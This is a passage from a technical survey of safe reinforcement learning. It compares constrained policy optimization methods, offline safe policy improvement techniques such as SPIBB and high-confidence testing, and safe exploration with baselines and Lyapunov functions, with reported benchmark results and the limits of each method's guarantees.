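Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei compared the two approaches in 2019 on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks they built at OpenAI. In each task, one of three robots (a point, a car or a four-legged "doggo") had to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box. The robot incurred a cost when it entered a hazardous area or hit a fragile object. The limit was an average cost of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. They tested PPO and TRPO without constraints, Lagrangian versions of both, and CPO.

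On the harder tasks from Achiam's thesis, the Lagrangian versions kept much closer to the cost limit than CPO, reversing the result of the original CPO experiments. A Lagrange multiplier depends on the cost the agent has actually incurred, so it keeps rising until that cost comes down. CPO relies on a surrogate, and if the surrogate underestimates the cost of every new policy, CPO can keep producing updates that violate the limit.

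Later work mostly uses Safety-Gymnasium, which Jiaming Ji and colleagues released in 2023. It keeps the older navigation tasks and adds running tasks in which the robot incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed limit. Most papers still set the cost limit to 25.

### Correcting the multiplier's delay

Belouadah and colleagues keep the Lagrangian method's gradual multiplier and add an immediate correction. When the policy exceeds its limit by c, their algorithm, CSPO, uses the price

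ν + f × c/‖b‖²,

where b is the cost gradient and f is a fraction between 0 and 1. The extra term disappears when the policy is back within the limit. Like the proportional term in a PID controller, it responds to the current excess, but its strength also depends on how sensitive the cost is to the parameters.

This sensitivity matters because the same penalty can have very different effects. In the circular example, the cost gradient has a length of 50. If the cost is 3 above the limit and f = 0.3, a full step along the extra term alone lowers the predicted cost by 0.9, or 30 per cent of the excess. If the gradient had a length of 5, the extra term would move the parameters ten times as far and still remove 30 per cent. A penalty with a fixed strength would remove only a hundredth as much of the excess with the shorter gradient.

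Unlike CPO's guarantees, CSPO's do not bound how far a policy may exceed the limit. Belouadah and colleagues prove that the extra term leaves the solutions of the constrained problem unchanged, and that a sufficiently small gradient step lowers the cost if the violation exceeds a threshold proportional to 1/f. Below that threshold, the reward may still push the cost up. The fraction f also needs tuning, and they used 0.85 for the running tasks and 0.3 for navigation. An automatic rule for setting f controlled the cost about as well but did not consistently improve the reward.

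*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) addresses a different part of the cycle. A multiplier falls while the policy is safe, so the reward can soon pull the policy back over the limit. For algorithms that reuse stored data, SGPC adds a second multiplier that never falls.

For each stored state in a training batch, SGPC generates 15 or 63 small random variations of the action the current policy proposes. It scores each variation by its distance from that action and by how far its predicted future cost exceeds the limit. If a variation scores better than the original action, SGPC pulls the policy towards it. The second multiplier sets the strength of the pull and rises whenever SGPC finds a better action. If the policy later becomes unsafe again, the pull returns at full strength. SGPC searches for better actions only during training updates, and the robot always executes the policy's own action.

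In the idealised version, any policy that meets all the constraints of SGPC's problem also stays within the original cost limit. The best policy under the original limit remains the best only if it also meets the new constraint, which it may not. On the platform with two routes, the best policy takes the short route one time in three, using up its permitted risk. SGPC's constraint applies to individual actions, so it can rule out the short route if the long route is among the alternatives SGPC tries. The theory also assumes exact predictions of future cost and gives no bound on violations during training.

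### Trust regions that avoid the limit

CPO's limit has no effect on an update until the predicted step would cross it. The policy can therefore head straight for the limit, where a small error in the surrogate is enough to cause a violation. *Embedding Safety into RL* introduces C-TRPO, which makes steps towards the limit more expensive from the start. Let m be the room left below the limit and a the predicted rise in cost. C-TRPO limits the quantity

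K + β × [a − (m−a) ln(m/(m−a))],

where K is the average KL divergence and β is usually 1. If a is larger than m, C-TRPO treats the quantity as infinite, so the trust region contains only policies that it predicts to be safe. For small a, the added term is roughly βa²/(2m), which means that the same rise in cost uses up more of the trust region as the policy gets closer to the limit.

The next table applies the three trust-region methods to the circular example. Each cell gives the predicted change in return, then in cost.

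| Current cost relative to limit | CPO | PCPO | C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 below | +10, +3 | +10, +3 | +8, +0.01 |
| 1 below | +9.0, +1 | +7.6, +1 | +8, +0.001 |
| 3 above | +2.8, −3 | +2.8, −3 | −6, −5 |
| 7 above | −6, −5 | −2, −7 | −6, −5 |

While the policy is safe, C-TRPO moves it almost parallel to the limit, which loses a fifth of the available return. When the policy is unsafe, C-TRPO updates it without using the reward, even in the third row, where CPO could still gain some. Recovery continues until the cost is 20 per cent below the limit, so that the next noisy update does not immediately cross it again.

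A theorem shows that, for flexible policy classes such as tabular softmax, a policy that starts safe stays safe and converges to the best safe policy if the steps are infinitely small and the gradients exact. For steps of finite size, the only guarantee is a worst-case bound like CPO's, with a somewhat smaller error term. The practical algorithm estimates the added term from the same surrogate cost as CPO, so its estimate of how close the policy is to the safety limit can still be wrong.

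### A cost limit of zero

A cost limit of 25 makes sense for wear on a motor but not for collisions with people. If costs cannot be negative, an expected cost of zero means that the policy almost never incurs any cost, which is the state-wise requirement. Wagner and colleagues show that CPO can get stuck when the limit is zero.

The example is structured like a bridge with a reward on it. On the bridge, one action is safe and earns the reward, while another incurs a cost. The best policy always steps onto the bridge and then takes the safe action. A robot that starts with random behaviour can reduce its cost by acting more safely on the bridge or by going there less often. CPO's recovery step targets the largest immediate reduction, and it never makes the robot step onto the bridge more often than before. A robot that initially steps onto the bridge half the time can therefore never earn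 more than half of the best possible return.

SB-TRPO calculates the largest cost reduction available in the trust region and requires each update to achieve only a fixed share of it, usually 75 per cent. The rest of the permitted change can go towards increasing reward. Wagner and colleagues prove that, for problems with finitely many states and actions, exact updates of this kind converge to the lowest possible cost and to the highest return among policies with that cost.

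The practical version blends CPO's recovery step with an ordinary TRPO step, using just enough of the recovery step to achieve the required cost reduction. In the circular example, the largest possible reduction is 5, so SB-TRPO has to lower the cost by 3.75. The blend lowers the return by 3.5, whereas the recovery step alone would lower it by 6. An exact solution would raise the return by 0.8, but Wagner and colleagues avoid computing it because the calculation is numerically fragile for large networks. They guarantee that a small enough step along the blend lowers the cost, but they guarantee no loss of return only if the recovery step does not lower the return, a condition this example does not meet.

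SB-TRPO was tested against ten other methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of zero and 20 million training steps. The navigation tasks were set to their hardest level. The table shows four of the seven tasks. Each cell gives the average return, then the share of episodes without any cost.

| Task | CPO | C-TRPO | PPO-Lagrangian | SB-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 0.96, 99% | 0.56, 97% | 8.7, 86% | 7.5, 99% |
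| Point Goal | −1.5, 86% | −2.5, 88% | 2.8, 47% | 2.4, 68% |
| Car Goal | −0.89, 82% | −2.1, 89% | 2.6, 45% | 2.1, 66% |
| Hopper | 880, 100% | 4.2, 100% | 890, 58% | 860, 100% |

SB-TRPO avoids the collapse in return seen with CPO and C-TRPO on the navigation tasks. But on the two Goal tasks, about a third of its episodes included a violation, more than with CPO or C-TRPO. Whether this is progress depends on the use, because a robot that stands still is useless but one that collides in a third of its runs is unsafe. Wagner and colleagues recommend additional safeguards at deployment.

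The zero limit is also difficult for Lagrangian methods. The cost can never be below the limit, so the multiplier can never decrease, and its starting value and learning rate matter a great deal.

### Limiting the chance of an expensive run

A limit on the average cost allows some runs to have much higher costs than others. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* instead limits the probability that a run's total cost exceeds d. Counting such runs directly gives a very weak signal, because if the permitted probability is 2 per cent, a policy at the limit exceeds d in only about one run in fifty.

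The method, Canary, uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost, which it can estimate from every run. Cantelli's inequality states that, for any distribution, the probability of a cost at least x above the mean is no more than σ²/(σ² + x²). To keep the probability of exceeding d at or below p, it is therefore enough that

d − μ ≥ σ√(1/p − 1).

For p = 0.02, the mean must be seven standard deviations below the limit, whereas a normal distribution would need only about two. Canary uses this large margin because the inequality holds for any distribution and because its estimates stay stable as p becomes small, provided that most runs have some cost. Its worst-case bounds limit how far an update can violate this stricter constraint, but they do not guarantee that any particular policy keeps the probability below p.

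The experiments used three tasks, including a re-implementation of Safety-Gymnasium's PointGoal, with 30 training runs per method and p = 0.02. The next table shows the average probability of exceeding the limit over the second half of training, followed by the return. CPO used the direct constraint on the number of high-cost runs. The third method, CVaR-CPO, limits the average cost of the worst 2 per cent of runs.

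| Task | CPO | CVaR-CPO | Canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt (battery use) | 3.0%, 203 | 3.8%, 123 | 0.2%, 81 |
| PointGoal | 6.0%, 12.1 | 1.5%, 6.4 | 1.1%, 4.0 |
| IcyLake (grid with ice) | 4.1%, 0.96 | 2.0%, 0.93 | 1.6%, 0.67 |

Canary had the fewest high-cost runs on every task but also the lowest return of these three methods. On PointGoal, 87 per cent of its training runs stayed within the permitted 2 per cent. CVaR-CPO achieved the same share with a higher return, so Canary's advantage on that task is small.

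Every Canary run on EcoAnt and PointGoal ended up violating its own constraint, which required the mean to be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. The mean was typically about six standard deviations below the limit on EcoAnt and five on PointGoal. The probability of exceeding the limit stayed low because the inequality allows for much worse distributions than the ones that occurred. Those distributions were still far from bell-shaped. The probability on EcoAnt was two in a thousand, while a bell-shaped distribution would have given around one in a billion.

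### Final costs on Safety-Gymnasium

The published results cannot be combined in one table because the papers use different cost limits, difficulty levels and amounts of training. The widest comparison with the usual limit of 25 is by Belouadah and colleagues, who trained 12 methods for 10 million steps with five runs each. The table shows five of these methods on seven of the nine tasks. Each cell gives the return, then the cost per episode, both averaged over the last 100 of 500 epochs, excluding extreme values.

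| Task | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PID Lagrangian | C-TRPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,056, 19.6 | 3,134, 24.3 | 3,190, 25.3 | 3,043, 18.0 | 3,232, 24.5 |
| Humanoid | 6,213, 18.3 | 6,415, 25.5 | 6,417, 26.4 | 5,451, 15.9 | 6,497, 18.0 |
| Hopper | 1,639, 28.1 | 607, 22.6 | 1,579, 21.4 | 1,597, 23.2 | 1,692, 7.1 |
| PointGoal | 22.6, 26.9 | 21.8, 22.0 | 6.4, 25.1 | 19.3, 24.8 | 23.8, 23.7 |
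| PointButton | 7.0, 25.0 | 9.1, 24.1 | 1.4, 24.0 | 6.5, 28.9 | 10.2, 24.4 |
| CarGoal | 26.7, 27.4 | 27.7, 26.8 | 6.2, 24.6 | 23.1, 28.3 | 27.1, 24.0 |
| CarButton | 0.9, 33.3 | 0.5, 25.8 | −1.4, 32.7 | 0.7, 34.8 | 0.7, 23.4 |

CSPO stays within the limit on all seven tasks and has the highest return among the methods in the table that do so. On HalfCheetah, which is not in the table, FOCOPS, the PID method and C-TRPO all have much higher returns than CSPO while staying within the limit. CPO's final costs are closer to the limit than expected from the 2019 benchmark, but it still exceeds the limit on four of the seven tasks. PPO-Lagrangian exceeds it on three, by less than 2.

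Researchers usually run the competing methods themselves, and they have more reason to tune their own. Belouadah and colleagues chose CSPO's correction strength separately for running and navigation, but list only one group of settings for each competitor. The PID method's poor returns on navigation may be weak evidence about PID control in general. Liu and colleagues combined PID control with a different learning algorithm in their SGPC experiments and reached a return of 26.2 on PointGoal, compared with 6.4 here. Likewise, C-TRPO's final cost was below the limit on average across tasks in *Embedding Safety into RL*, but above it on three of the four navigation tasks in the table.

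The amount of training also matters. In the SGPC experiments, CPO's return on PointGoal was only 7.1 after 3 million steps, and its return on several tasks was still rising. SGPC is better compared with SAC-Lagrangian, which is based on the same algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC). With a cost limit of 25, SAC-Lagrangian ended above the limit on four of eight tasks, with an average cost of 195 on one of them. Adding SGPC brought the average cost to between 0 and 14.4 on every task, and it raised the return on five tasks and lowered it on three. On PointGoal, episode costs had a mean of 12.6 and a standard deviation of 16.7, so some episodes probably went well over 25.

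### Cost during training

An agent can violate the cost limit many times during training and still end with a low cost. For a robot that learns in the real world, the total cost over training matters more than the final cost. Ray and colleagues already reported the average cost over all of training in 2019. *Embedding Safety into RL* measures *cost regret*, the sum of the excess over the limit for every policy the agent uses. Policies below the limit count as zero, so a cautious policy cannot offset an earlier unsafe one.

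The ranking changes when the methods are compared by cost regret. Of the methods that ended within the limit, TRPO-Lagrangian had by far the highest regret, because its cost repeatedly rose above the limit and fell back during training. FOCOPS and CUP also combined good returns with high regret. C-TRPO had about as little regret as PCPO and a better return. P3O, a penalty method, had the lowest regret, but its cost stayed so far below the limit that it lost reward.

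Belouadah and colleagues count the epochs in which the average cost was above the limit, excluding the first 30 per cent of training. They also measure how many epochs a method took to get back under the limit. The table gives both numbers in that order.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PID Lagrangian | FOCOPS | CUP | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 112, 7.1 | 144, 6.5 | 215, 21.5 | 98, 9.3 | 66, 3.1 |
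| PointButton | 83, 5.1 | 125, 5.0 | 130, 9.5 | 126, 12.2 | 104, 3.7 |
| Ant | 122, 14.0 | 135, 8.9 | 150, 24.0 | 125, 21.4 | 123, 5.2 |
| Humanoid | 140, 9.7 | 124, 6.5 | 79, 8.1 | 36, 6.3 | 101, 4.9 |

CSPO recovers fastest in all four rows, though APPO, another Lagrangian method with an added penalty, recovered faster on three of the nine tasks. The evidence that CSPO violates the limit less often is weaker. It had the fewest violating epochs on five of the nine tasks, but it had as many as PPO-Lagrangian on Ant and nearly three times as many as CUP on Humanoid. Each epoch contains 20,000 steps, so even the 66 violating epochs on PointGoal amount to 1.3 million steps with policies whose average cost was above the limit.

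In these counts, an excess of 0.1 counts the same as an excess of 50. A method that settles at the limit will be slightly above it about half the time because of noise, so it will look worse than one that has a few severe violations. Cost regret measures the size of the excess but not how it varied across episodes. Canary's figures reflect individual episodes, but only for the second half of training, after the worst of the early exploration.

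SB-TRPO's results cover only the end of training. Wagner and colleagues assume the agent learns in a simulator or another controlled setting where violations do no harm, and they explicitly do not address safe exploration. Liu and colleagues plot SGPC's cost in test episodes throughout training, and these curves oscillate less than those of the Lagrangian methods. Liu and colleagues do not report the total cost the robot incurred while collecting its training data.

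## Changing a policy only where stored data support it

An agent trained with TRPO or CPO has to run each new policy to collect data for the next update. In some settings even one bad policy is unacceptable, because it could stay in use for a long time. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) gives the examples of crop management and clinical tests, where the outcome of a treatment may take years to appear, and of software on many devices that nobody can patch quickly.

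In such settings a baseline policy π_b has often been running for a while, and a record of its trajectories exists. *Offline* reinforcement learning trains a new policy from this record without further trials. *Safe policy improvement* adds the condition that, with probability at least 1−ω,

J(π) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ,

where ζ is the loss the designer tolerates. This is a version of monotonic improvement for a single update from a fixed dataset. An algorithm can test a finished candidate before deployment, or it can restrict beforehand where the candidate may differ from the baseline.

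### Testing a candidate before deployment

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, use a test with four steps:

1. Put a fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to choose one candidate policy that should perform well and pass the test.
3. Use the test set to calculate a lower bound on the candidate's return that holds with probability 1−ω.
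4. Deploy the candidate if this bound is at least as high as the required return, for example the baseline's. Otherwise, keep the baseline.

The split matters because each test can wrongly pass a bad policy with probability ω. With ω = 0.05, testing two candidates on the same data could raise the chance of an error to 10 per cent, and testing a hundred could make an error almost certain, so the algorithm tests only one.

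When there are few trajectories, the search tends to find a candidate that looks very good on the training set but fails the test. To reduce this risk, Thomas and colleagues mix the candidate with the baseline, as in conservative policy iteration, and choose the mixing weight by cross-validation. The safety guarantee comes from the test and does not depend on the mixing weight.

### Why long episodes make the test difficult

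The test has to estimate the candidate's return from trajectories that the baseline produced. TRPO's surrogate corrects for the changed probability of each action but not for the changed state visits. *Importance weighting* corrects for both by multiplying the probability ratios along the whole trajectory:

w = Πₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_b(aₜ|sₜ).

The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel. The average of w times the return is an unbiased estimate of J(π), as long as the baseline has some chance of taking every action the candidate might take.

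Suppose at every step the baseline moves away from the ledge with probability 0.90 and towards it with probability 0.10, while the candidate uses 0.95 and 0.05. Each step away multiplies the weight by 1.056, and each step towards the ledge halves it.

| Steps per crossing | Weight of a typical crossing | Largest possible weight | Average squared weight | 1,000 crossings are worth about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
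| 10 | 0.81 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 760 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 220 | 15 | 65 |
| 300 | 0.002 | 11 million | 3,700 | less than 1 |

The average weight is always 1, so if most crossings have a tiny weight, a few rare ones dominate the estimate. The last column divides 1,000 by the average squared weight, a common rule of thumb for how many of the candidate's own crossings would be equally informative. A candidate that never steps towards the ledge is even harder to test, because only crossings without any such step have a weight above zero. Among crossings of 100 steps, that is about one in 38,000. Laroche and colleagues cite a proof that the amount of data such tests need grows exponentially with episode length.

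### Lower bounds and measured error rates

Thomas and colleagues compare three lower bounds. The most conservative, from their *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), makes no assumption about how the weighted returns are distributed. It caps very large values, which can only lower the estimate, and subtracts a margin for sampling error. The second uses a t-test, which assumes that the average is normally distributed, and the third uses a bootstrap, which estimates the average's variation by resampling the data 2,000 times. These two usually need less data, but their true error rate can exceed ω.

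One test used Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley. With the cautious bound, the algorithm never changed the policy when it had 50 trajectories, but it found an improvement with 900, or with 400 if it used cross-validation. When the algorithm ran repeatedly, collecting new data with each policy that passed, the bootstrap version could improve the policy after as few as 50 trajectories. Conservative policy iteration would have needed more trajectories for a single policy change than the whole gridworld experiment covered.

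With ω = 0.05, no policy with a return below the required level passed the tests in the gridworld or in a marketing task built from a large company's data. On Mountain Car, the error rate was below 0.6 per cent. These rates suggest that the tests are stricter than they need to be. However, the repeated runs reused old test data, which the proof does not allow after the first policy change. The marketing result also comes from only ten runs, too few to check a 5 per cent risk reliably.

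### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

*Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping* (SPIBB), by Laroche and colleagues, avoids importance weights by building a model of the environment. It estimates transition probabilities and rewards from the data and counts how often each state-action pair occurs. If a pair occurs fewer than N∧ times, the new policy must keep the baseline's probability for that action. In each state, the remaining probability goes to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated value. The algorithm re-estimates the values and repeats this step until the policy stops changing.

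Laroche and colleagues illustrate the rule with a state that has four actions:

| Action | Estimated value | Enough samples? | Baseline | SPIBB | Looser variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Action 4 looks best, but its estimate is based on few samples, so SPIBB does not raise its probability. The looser variant can lower the probability of a rarely sampled action but not raise it. This variant has no proof of safe improvement, although it did better in most of the experiments.

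For SPIBB itself, the safe-improvement condition holds with

ζ = [4V_max/(1−γ)] × √[(2/N∧) ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/ω)] − G,

where V_max is the largest possible return in absolute value, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and G is the improvement that the model predicts. Earlier theory required enough samples of *every* pair, whereas SPIBB needs them only for the pairs where it changes the policy. The proof assumes that the baseline collected the data.

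The bound is still extremely loose. Laroche and colleagues used a gridworld with 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and returns between 0 and 1. With N∧ = 20 and ω = 0.05, the permitted loss is about 128 before subtracting the predicted improvement. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 33 million samples of each state-action pair that SPIBB can change. In practice, researchers choose N∧ by experiment.

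### How often SPIBB made the policy worse

In the gridworld, the agent moved in the intended direction only 75 per cent of the time. The baseline's return was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random datasets at each size from 10 to 10,000 trajectories and trained a policy on each. They report the average return and the average over the worst 1 per cent of policies, but not how often a policy was worse than the baseline. However, if the worst 1 per cent are better than the baseline on average, fewer than 1 per cent of all policies can be worse than it.

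The looser variant met this standard, and so did SPIBB, except with 10 trajectories and a low N∧. Ordinary offline learning, which chooses the best policy for the estimated model, outperformed the baseline on average but often produced very bad policies, sometimes even from large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that a large dataset contained them only once or twice, and a single lucky outcome could make such an action look excellent.

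The test from "High Confidence Policy Improvement" was nearly safe in the same comparison. Laroche and colleagues set ω to 0.9, a nominal confidence of only 10 per cent, because this gave the best compromise between safety and improvement.

How well SPIBB performs also depends on the quality of the baseline. On randomly generated problems with 50 states, only the SPIBB methods stayed reasonably safe in the worst 1 per cent of runs when the baseline was already close to optimal, though even they could lose some return, as the theorem permits. When the baseline was poor, almost any change was an improvement, and SPIBB was too cautious with small datasets.

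The theorem does not cover the version of SPIBB that uses a neural network. This version learned to steer a simulated helicopter using 10,000 to 30,000 recorded steps. Because states rarely repeat, it counted similar states instead of identical ones. Over 300 runs, standard deep Q-learning performed worse than the baseline on average, while SPIBB performed better. With N∧ of at least 8, SPIBB also beat the baseline in the worst tenth of runs.

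### Limiting change in proportion to estimated error

SPIBB treats a pair with N∧ − 1 samples as unknown and a pair with N∧ samples as fully reliable. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace this threshold with an error budget ε in each state:

Σₐ e(s,a) |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε.

Here e(s,a) is a bound on the estimation error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. In the 25-state gridworld with ω = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the agent can move about 25 percentage points of probability between two actions with 400 samples each, but only about 4 points if the action that gains probability has 4 samples. With N∧ = 20, SPIBB could move any amount in the first case and nothing in the second.

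Suppose also that, in the estimated model, the new policy's expected advantage over the baseline is zero or more in every state. Nadjahi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−ω, the new policy's true value in every state is then at least the baseline's value minus

εV_max/(1−γ).

This follows from the performance-difference identity, because the error in the estimated advantage is at most εV_max per step. To limit the loss to 0.1 in the gridworld, ε has to be 0.005. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from one action to another then takes about 27,000 samples of each.

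This guarantee covers a single improvement step. The full algorithm, Soft-SPIBB, repeats the step many times, and its bound grows with the cube of 1/(1−γ). This bound holds only if the expected estimation error grows only slightly from one step to the next, by at most about 5 per cent when γ = 0.95.

Unlike this error budget, the radius of TRPO's trust region does not depend on how much data supports a particular change. Nadjahi and colleagues argue that such a limit does not work well with a fixed dataset. It is too conservative if it is always measured from the baseline. If it is measured from the latest policy instead, many small updates eventually lead to the same policy as ordinary offline learning, with all its errors.

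On random problems, Soft-SPIBB did better than SPIBB both on average and in the worst runs. The worst 0.1 per cent of runs were safe, except that they were slightly unsafe with the strongest baseline and fewer than 20 trajectories. On the helicopter task with the best ε, Soft-SPIBB's worst tenth of runs did better than the baseline's average. But Nadjahi and colleagues tuned ε and the competing methods' settings beforehand in simulation. A designer who has only stored data cannot do this, and so should expect worse results than those at the best setting.

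### Results from 2025 and 2026

Much recent work aims to reduce the data these methods need. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, pool samples from state-action pairs that the designer knows have the same transition probabilities. On an icy grid, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same on every square. In two of five test environments, pooling reduced the data needed by more than a factor of 100.

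Pooling also spreads errors, because one wrong estimate affects many states. Engelen and colleagues ran each experiment with 1,024 random seeds, and in three environments some of the new policies were worse than the baseline. These losses were larger with pooling than with ordinary SPIBB. All were within the permitted ζ, but in the Taxi environment ζ was about 2,895, so staying within it is weak evidence of safety. Raising N∧ from 200 to 1,000 reduced the losses in the one environment where they tried it.

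*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studies one-off decisions such as whether to treat a patient. Its algorithm finds a set of policies that look nearly optimal and abstains where they disagree, leaving the decision to an expert or a default policy. Disagreement can reveal uncertainty about a patient even when no case repeats, so the method does not need SPIBB's counts. *SNPL* (2025) applies the deployment test to several objectives at once and returns the baseline unless a candidate policy passes on all of them.

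To handle long episodes, *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) selects complete trajectories that incurred no cost and trains a policy to imitate them. In the paper's corridor example, this method needs only some safe trajectories in the data, whereas reweighting individual steps requires a range of weights that grows with the corridor's length. However, a trajectory can be safe by luck. On the platform with two routes, 97 in 100 crossings by the short route end without a fall, so selecting safe crossings would hardly discourage a robot from using it.

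In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) point out that SPIBB assumes a safe baseline and does not limit the probability of reaching unsafe states. They add a *shield*, which removes dangerous actions from the agent's choices. The designer specifies which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, and the algorithm estimates a range for each transition probability. It then removes every action whose worst-case risk exceeds a threshold, including actions in the baseline that SPIBB copies.

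Galesloot and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on each of four benchmarks. Shielding helped most with small datasets. In a Pacman maze with 118,000 states, the worst 1 per cent of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On Frozen Lake, small datasets led to policies that avoided the holes in the ice but never reached the goal.

The threshold is 20 per cent in three of the benchmarks. It applies separately in each state and does not account for risks the agent has already taken. If an action carries a 15 per cent risk and the agent could act safely afterwards, the shield allows it. An agent that took such an action five times would have about a 56 per cent chance of reaching an unsafe state.

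### Learning beyond the stored data

Following a policy that takes only actions found in the stored data gives no information about other actions. If the baseline always takes the long route across the platform, the data contain no crossing by the short route. SPIBB then copies the baseline where the routes divide, and it cannot change a completely deterministic baseline at all. In the deployment test, every stored crossing has a weight of zero for a candidate that always takes the short route, so that candidate cannot pass.

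This caution may be what the designer wants for a single update to a medical treatment, but an agent meant to keep improving has to collect new data. SPIBB allows a little of this because it keeps the baseline's probabilities for rare actions. The agent therefore still tries them occasionally, and after enough rounds their counts may reach N∧. Laroche and colleagues note that the looser variant may be worse for collecting data, since it can stop trying a rare action altogether.

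The risk of accepting a bad policy also grows with repeated updates. "High Confidence Policy Improvement" gave the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds as at most 2ω. Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to kω in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. With ω = 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 100 per cent after 20 rounds. As with guaranteed gradient steps, the agent can divide a fixed total risk among the rounds, but each test then needs more data.

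The test also favours policies that resemble the one that collected the data, because their importance weights vary less and their lower bounds are tighter. An agent that deploys only one policy per round may therefore stay within a narrow range of behaviour, even if equally good policies exist outside it. In *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018) instead deploy several policies that passed the test and divide the trials equally among them. They prove that equal division is the best choice in the worst case if the aim is to estimate the next candidates with similar precision. The average variance of the estimates is no higher than if one of the policies were deployed at random.

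Cohen and colleagues compared the two approaches on a 4 × 4 gridworld, with 40 trajectories per round and 50 runs. Diverse exploration found and confirmed an optimal policy in every run, after 16 rounds on average. Deploying a single policy took 22 rounds and failed to confirm an optimal policy in 5 runs. The final normalised return was 0.73 with diverse exploration and 0.65 with a single policy. Total return over training rose by only 5 per cent on Mountain Car and 3 per cent on Acrobot, a task with a two-link pendulum. The share of policies that wrongly passed was well below 5 per cent in all three tasks.

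This method deals well with the problem of staying too close to one policy, but it only partly answers the larger objection. It helps little when all the safe policies are alike, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. It also cannot find the short route if no policy that passes the test takes it.

The safety claim is also weaker than for a single test. The test uses the t-test bound. Because it checks many candidates at once, it controls the expected share of bad policies among those that pass. If ten policies pass in every round and this share is 5 per cent, the agent deploys an average of one bad policy every two rounds. Cohen and colleagues define safety by a policy's expected return, so even a policy that passes correctly may visit dangerous states.

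## Restricting exploration itself

The methods described so far restrict how a policy changes. Once an update passes their checks, the robot takes whatever actions the new policy selects, so a bad update that passes leads directly to bad actions. Another family of methods restricts the actions themselves. If a rule keeps the robot at least a metre from the ledge, the robot stays on the platform even when a bad update produces a policy that would steer it toward the edge. The learning algorithm can therefore take update steps of any size.

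Some of these methods keep the agent inside a region estimated to be safe and enlarge that region as data come in. Others check each action just before the agent carries it out and replace it if it looks dangerous. In both cases, the agent needs some information about what is dangerous before it has experienced any danger.

### Small noise around a baseline

García and Fernández (2014) introduced an early method of the first kind, PI-SRL, in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*. It starts from a baseline policy that is safe but performs poorly. The agent stores states it has visited, each with an action. A new state counts as *known* if it lies within a set distance of a stored state. In a known state, the agent takes the stored action plus a little random noise with standard deviation σ. In an unknown state, it follows the baseline policy until it returns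 to a known state.

The agent learns from an episode only if the return was within 5 per cent of the best so far. It replaces a stored action if the noisy version did better than expected, and it adds the unknown states it passed through to its memory. In a parking task, the simulated car first copied the baseline's long path around an obstacle. After 200 trials, it was taking a shorter path on the other side and had dropped the old one from its memory.

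The takeover rule also matters when the agent first copies the baseline. On a simulated helicopter, recording the baseline for 100 episodes produced 600,000 stored cases, but the copy still crashed continuously. Small copying errors carried it into states where the nearest stored action was wrong. When the baseline took over in those states during copying, fewer than 50,000 cases were enough to produce a copy that did not crash.

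PI-SRL has no proof of safety, and how safe it is depends on the noise level. With σ = 0.0009, the car had no collisions in 500 trials but parked only slightly better than the baseline. With σ = 0.09, it earned the highest total reward but collided 78.8 times on average, or in about one trial in six. The helicopter had no crashes in 5,000 episodes at a medium noise level. At a higher level it did crash, but its losses were less than half as large. García and Fernández recommend starting with very little noise and raising it until the policy is good enough or the damage is too high, so on a real robot the designer would find the upper limit by causing accidents.

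### Lyapunov functions

Control engineers use a *Lyapunov function* to prove that a system stays within bounds. The function assigns each state a number that never rises as the system runs. One example is the energy of a pendulum with friction. Because this energy never rises, a pendulum that starts with too little energy to swing over the top will never do so.

In 2017, Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues combined this idea with a learned model of the dynamics. Their algorithm searches for the largest region in which the Lyapunov function falls at every step under all models that fit the data, and it experiments only inside that region. The new data rule out some of the models, so the region can grow. The designer has to supply the Lyapunov function, a first policy that is safe in some small region, and a limit on how abruptly the dynamics can change. The agent then stays in the safe region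 with high probability. In the published experiment, the algorithm learned to balance a simulated pendulum without letting it fall.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) notes that this method relies on resetting the system at every time step and dividing the state space into a grid. The helicopter's state has 12 variables, so even ten cells per variable would make a trillion cells.

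Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) apply Lyapunov functions to expected cost in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They consider episodes that end, without discounting. Let c(s) be the cost of being in state s and d the limit on the expected total. They look for a function L that is at most d in the starting state, and they allow only policies for which

c(s) + E[L(s′)] ≤ L(s) in every state,

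where s′ is the next state. The expected cost of each step is then no larger than the expected drop in L. Over a whole episode, the total drop is at most L's starting value, so the expected total cost is at most d.

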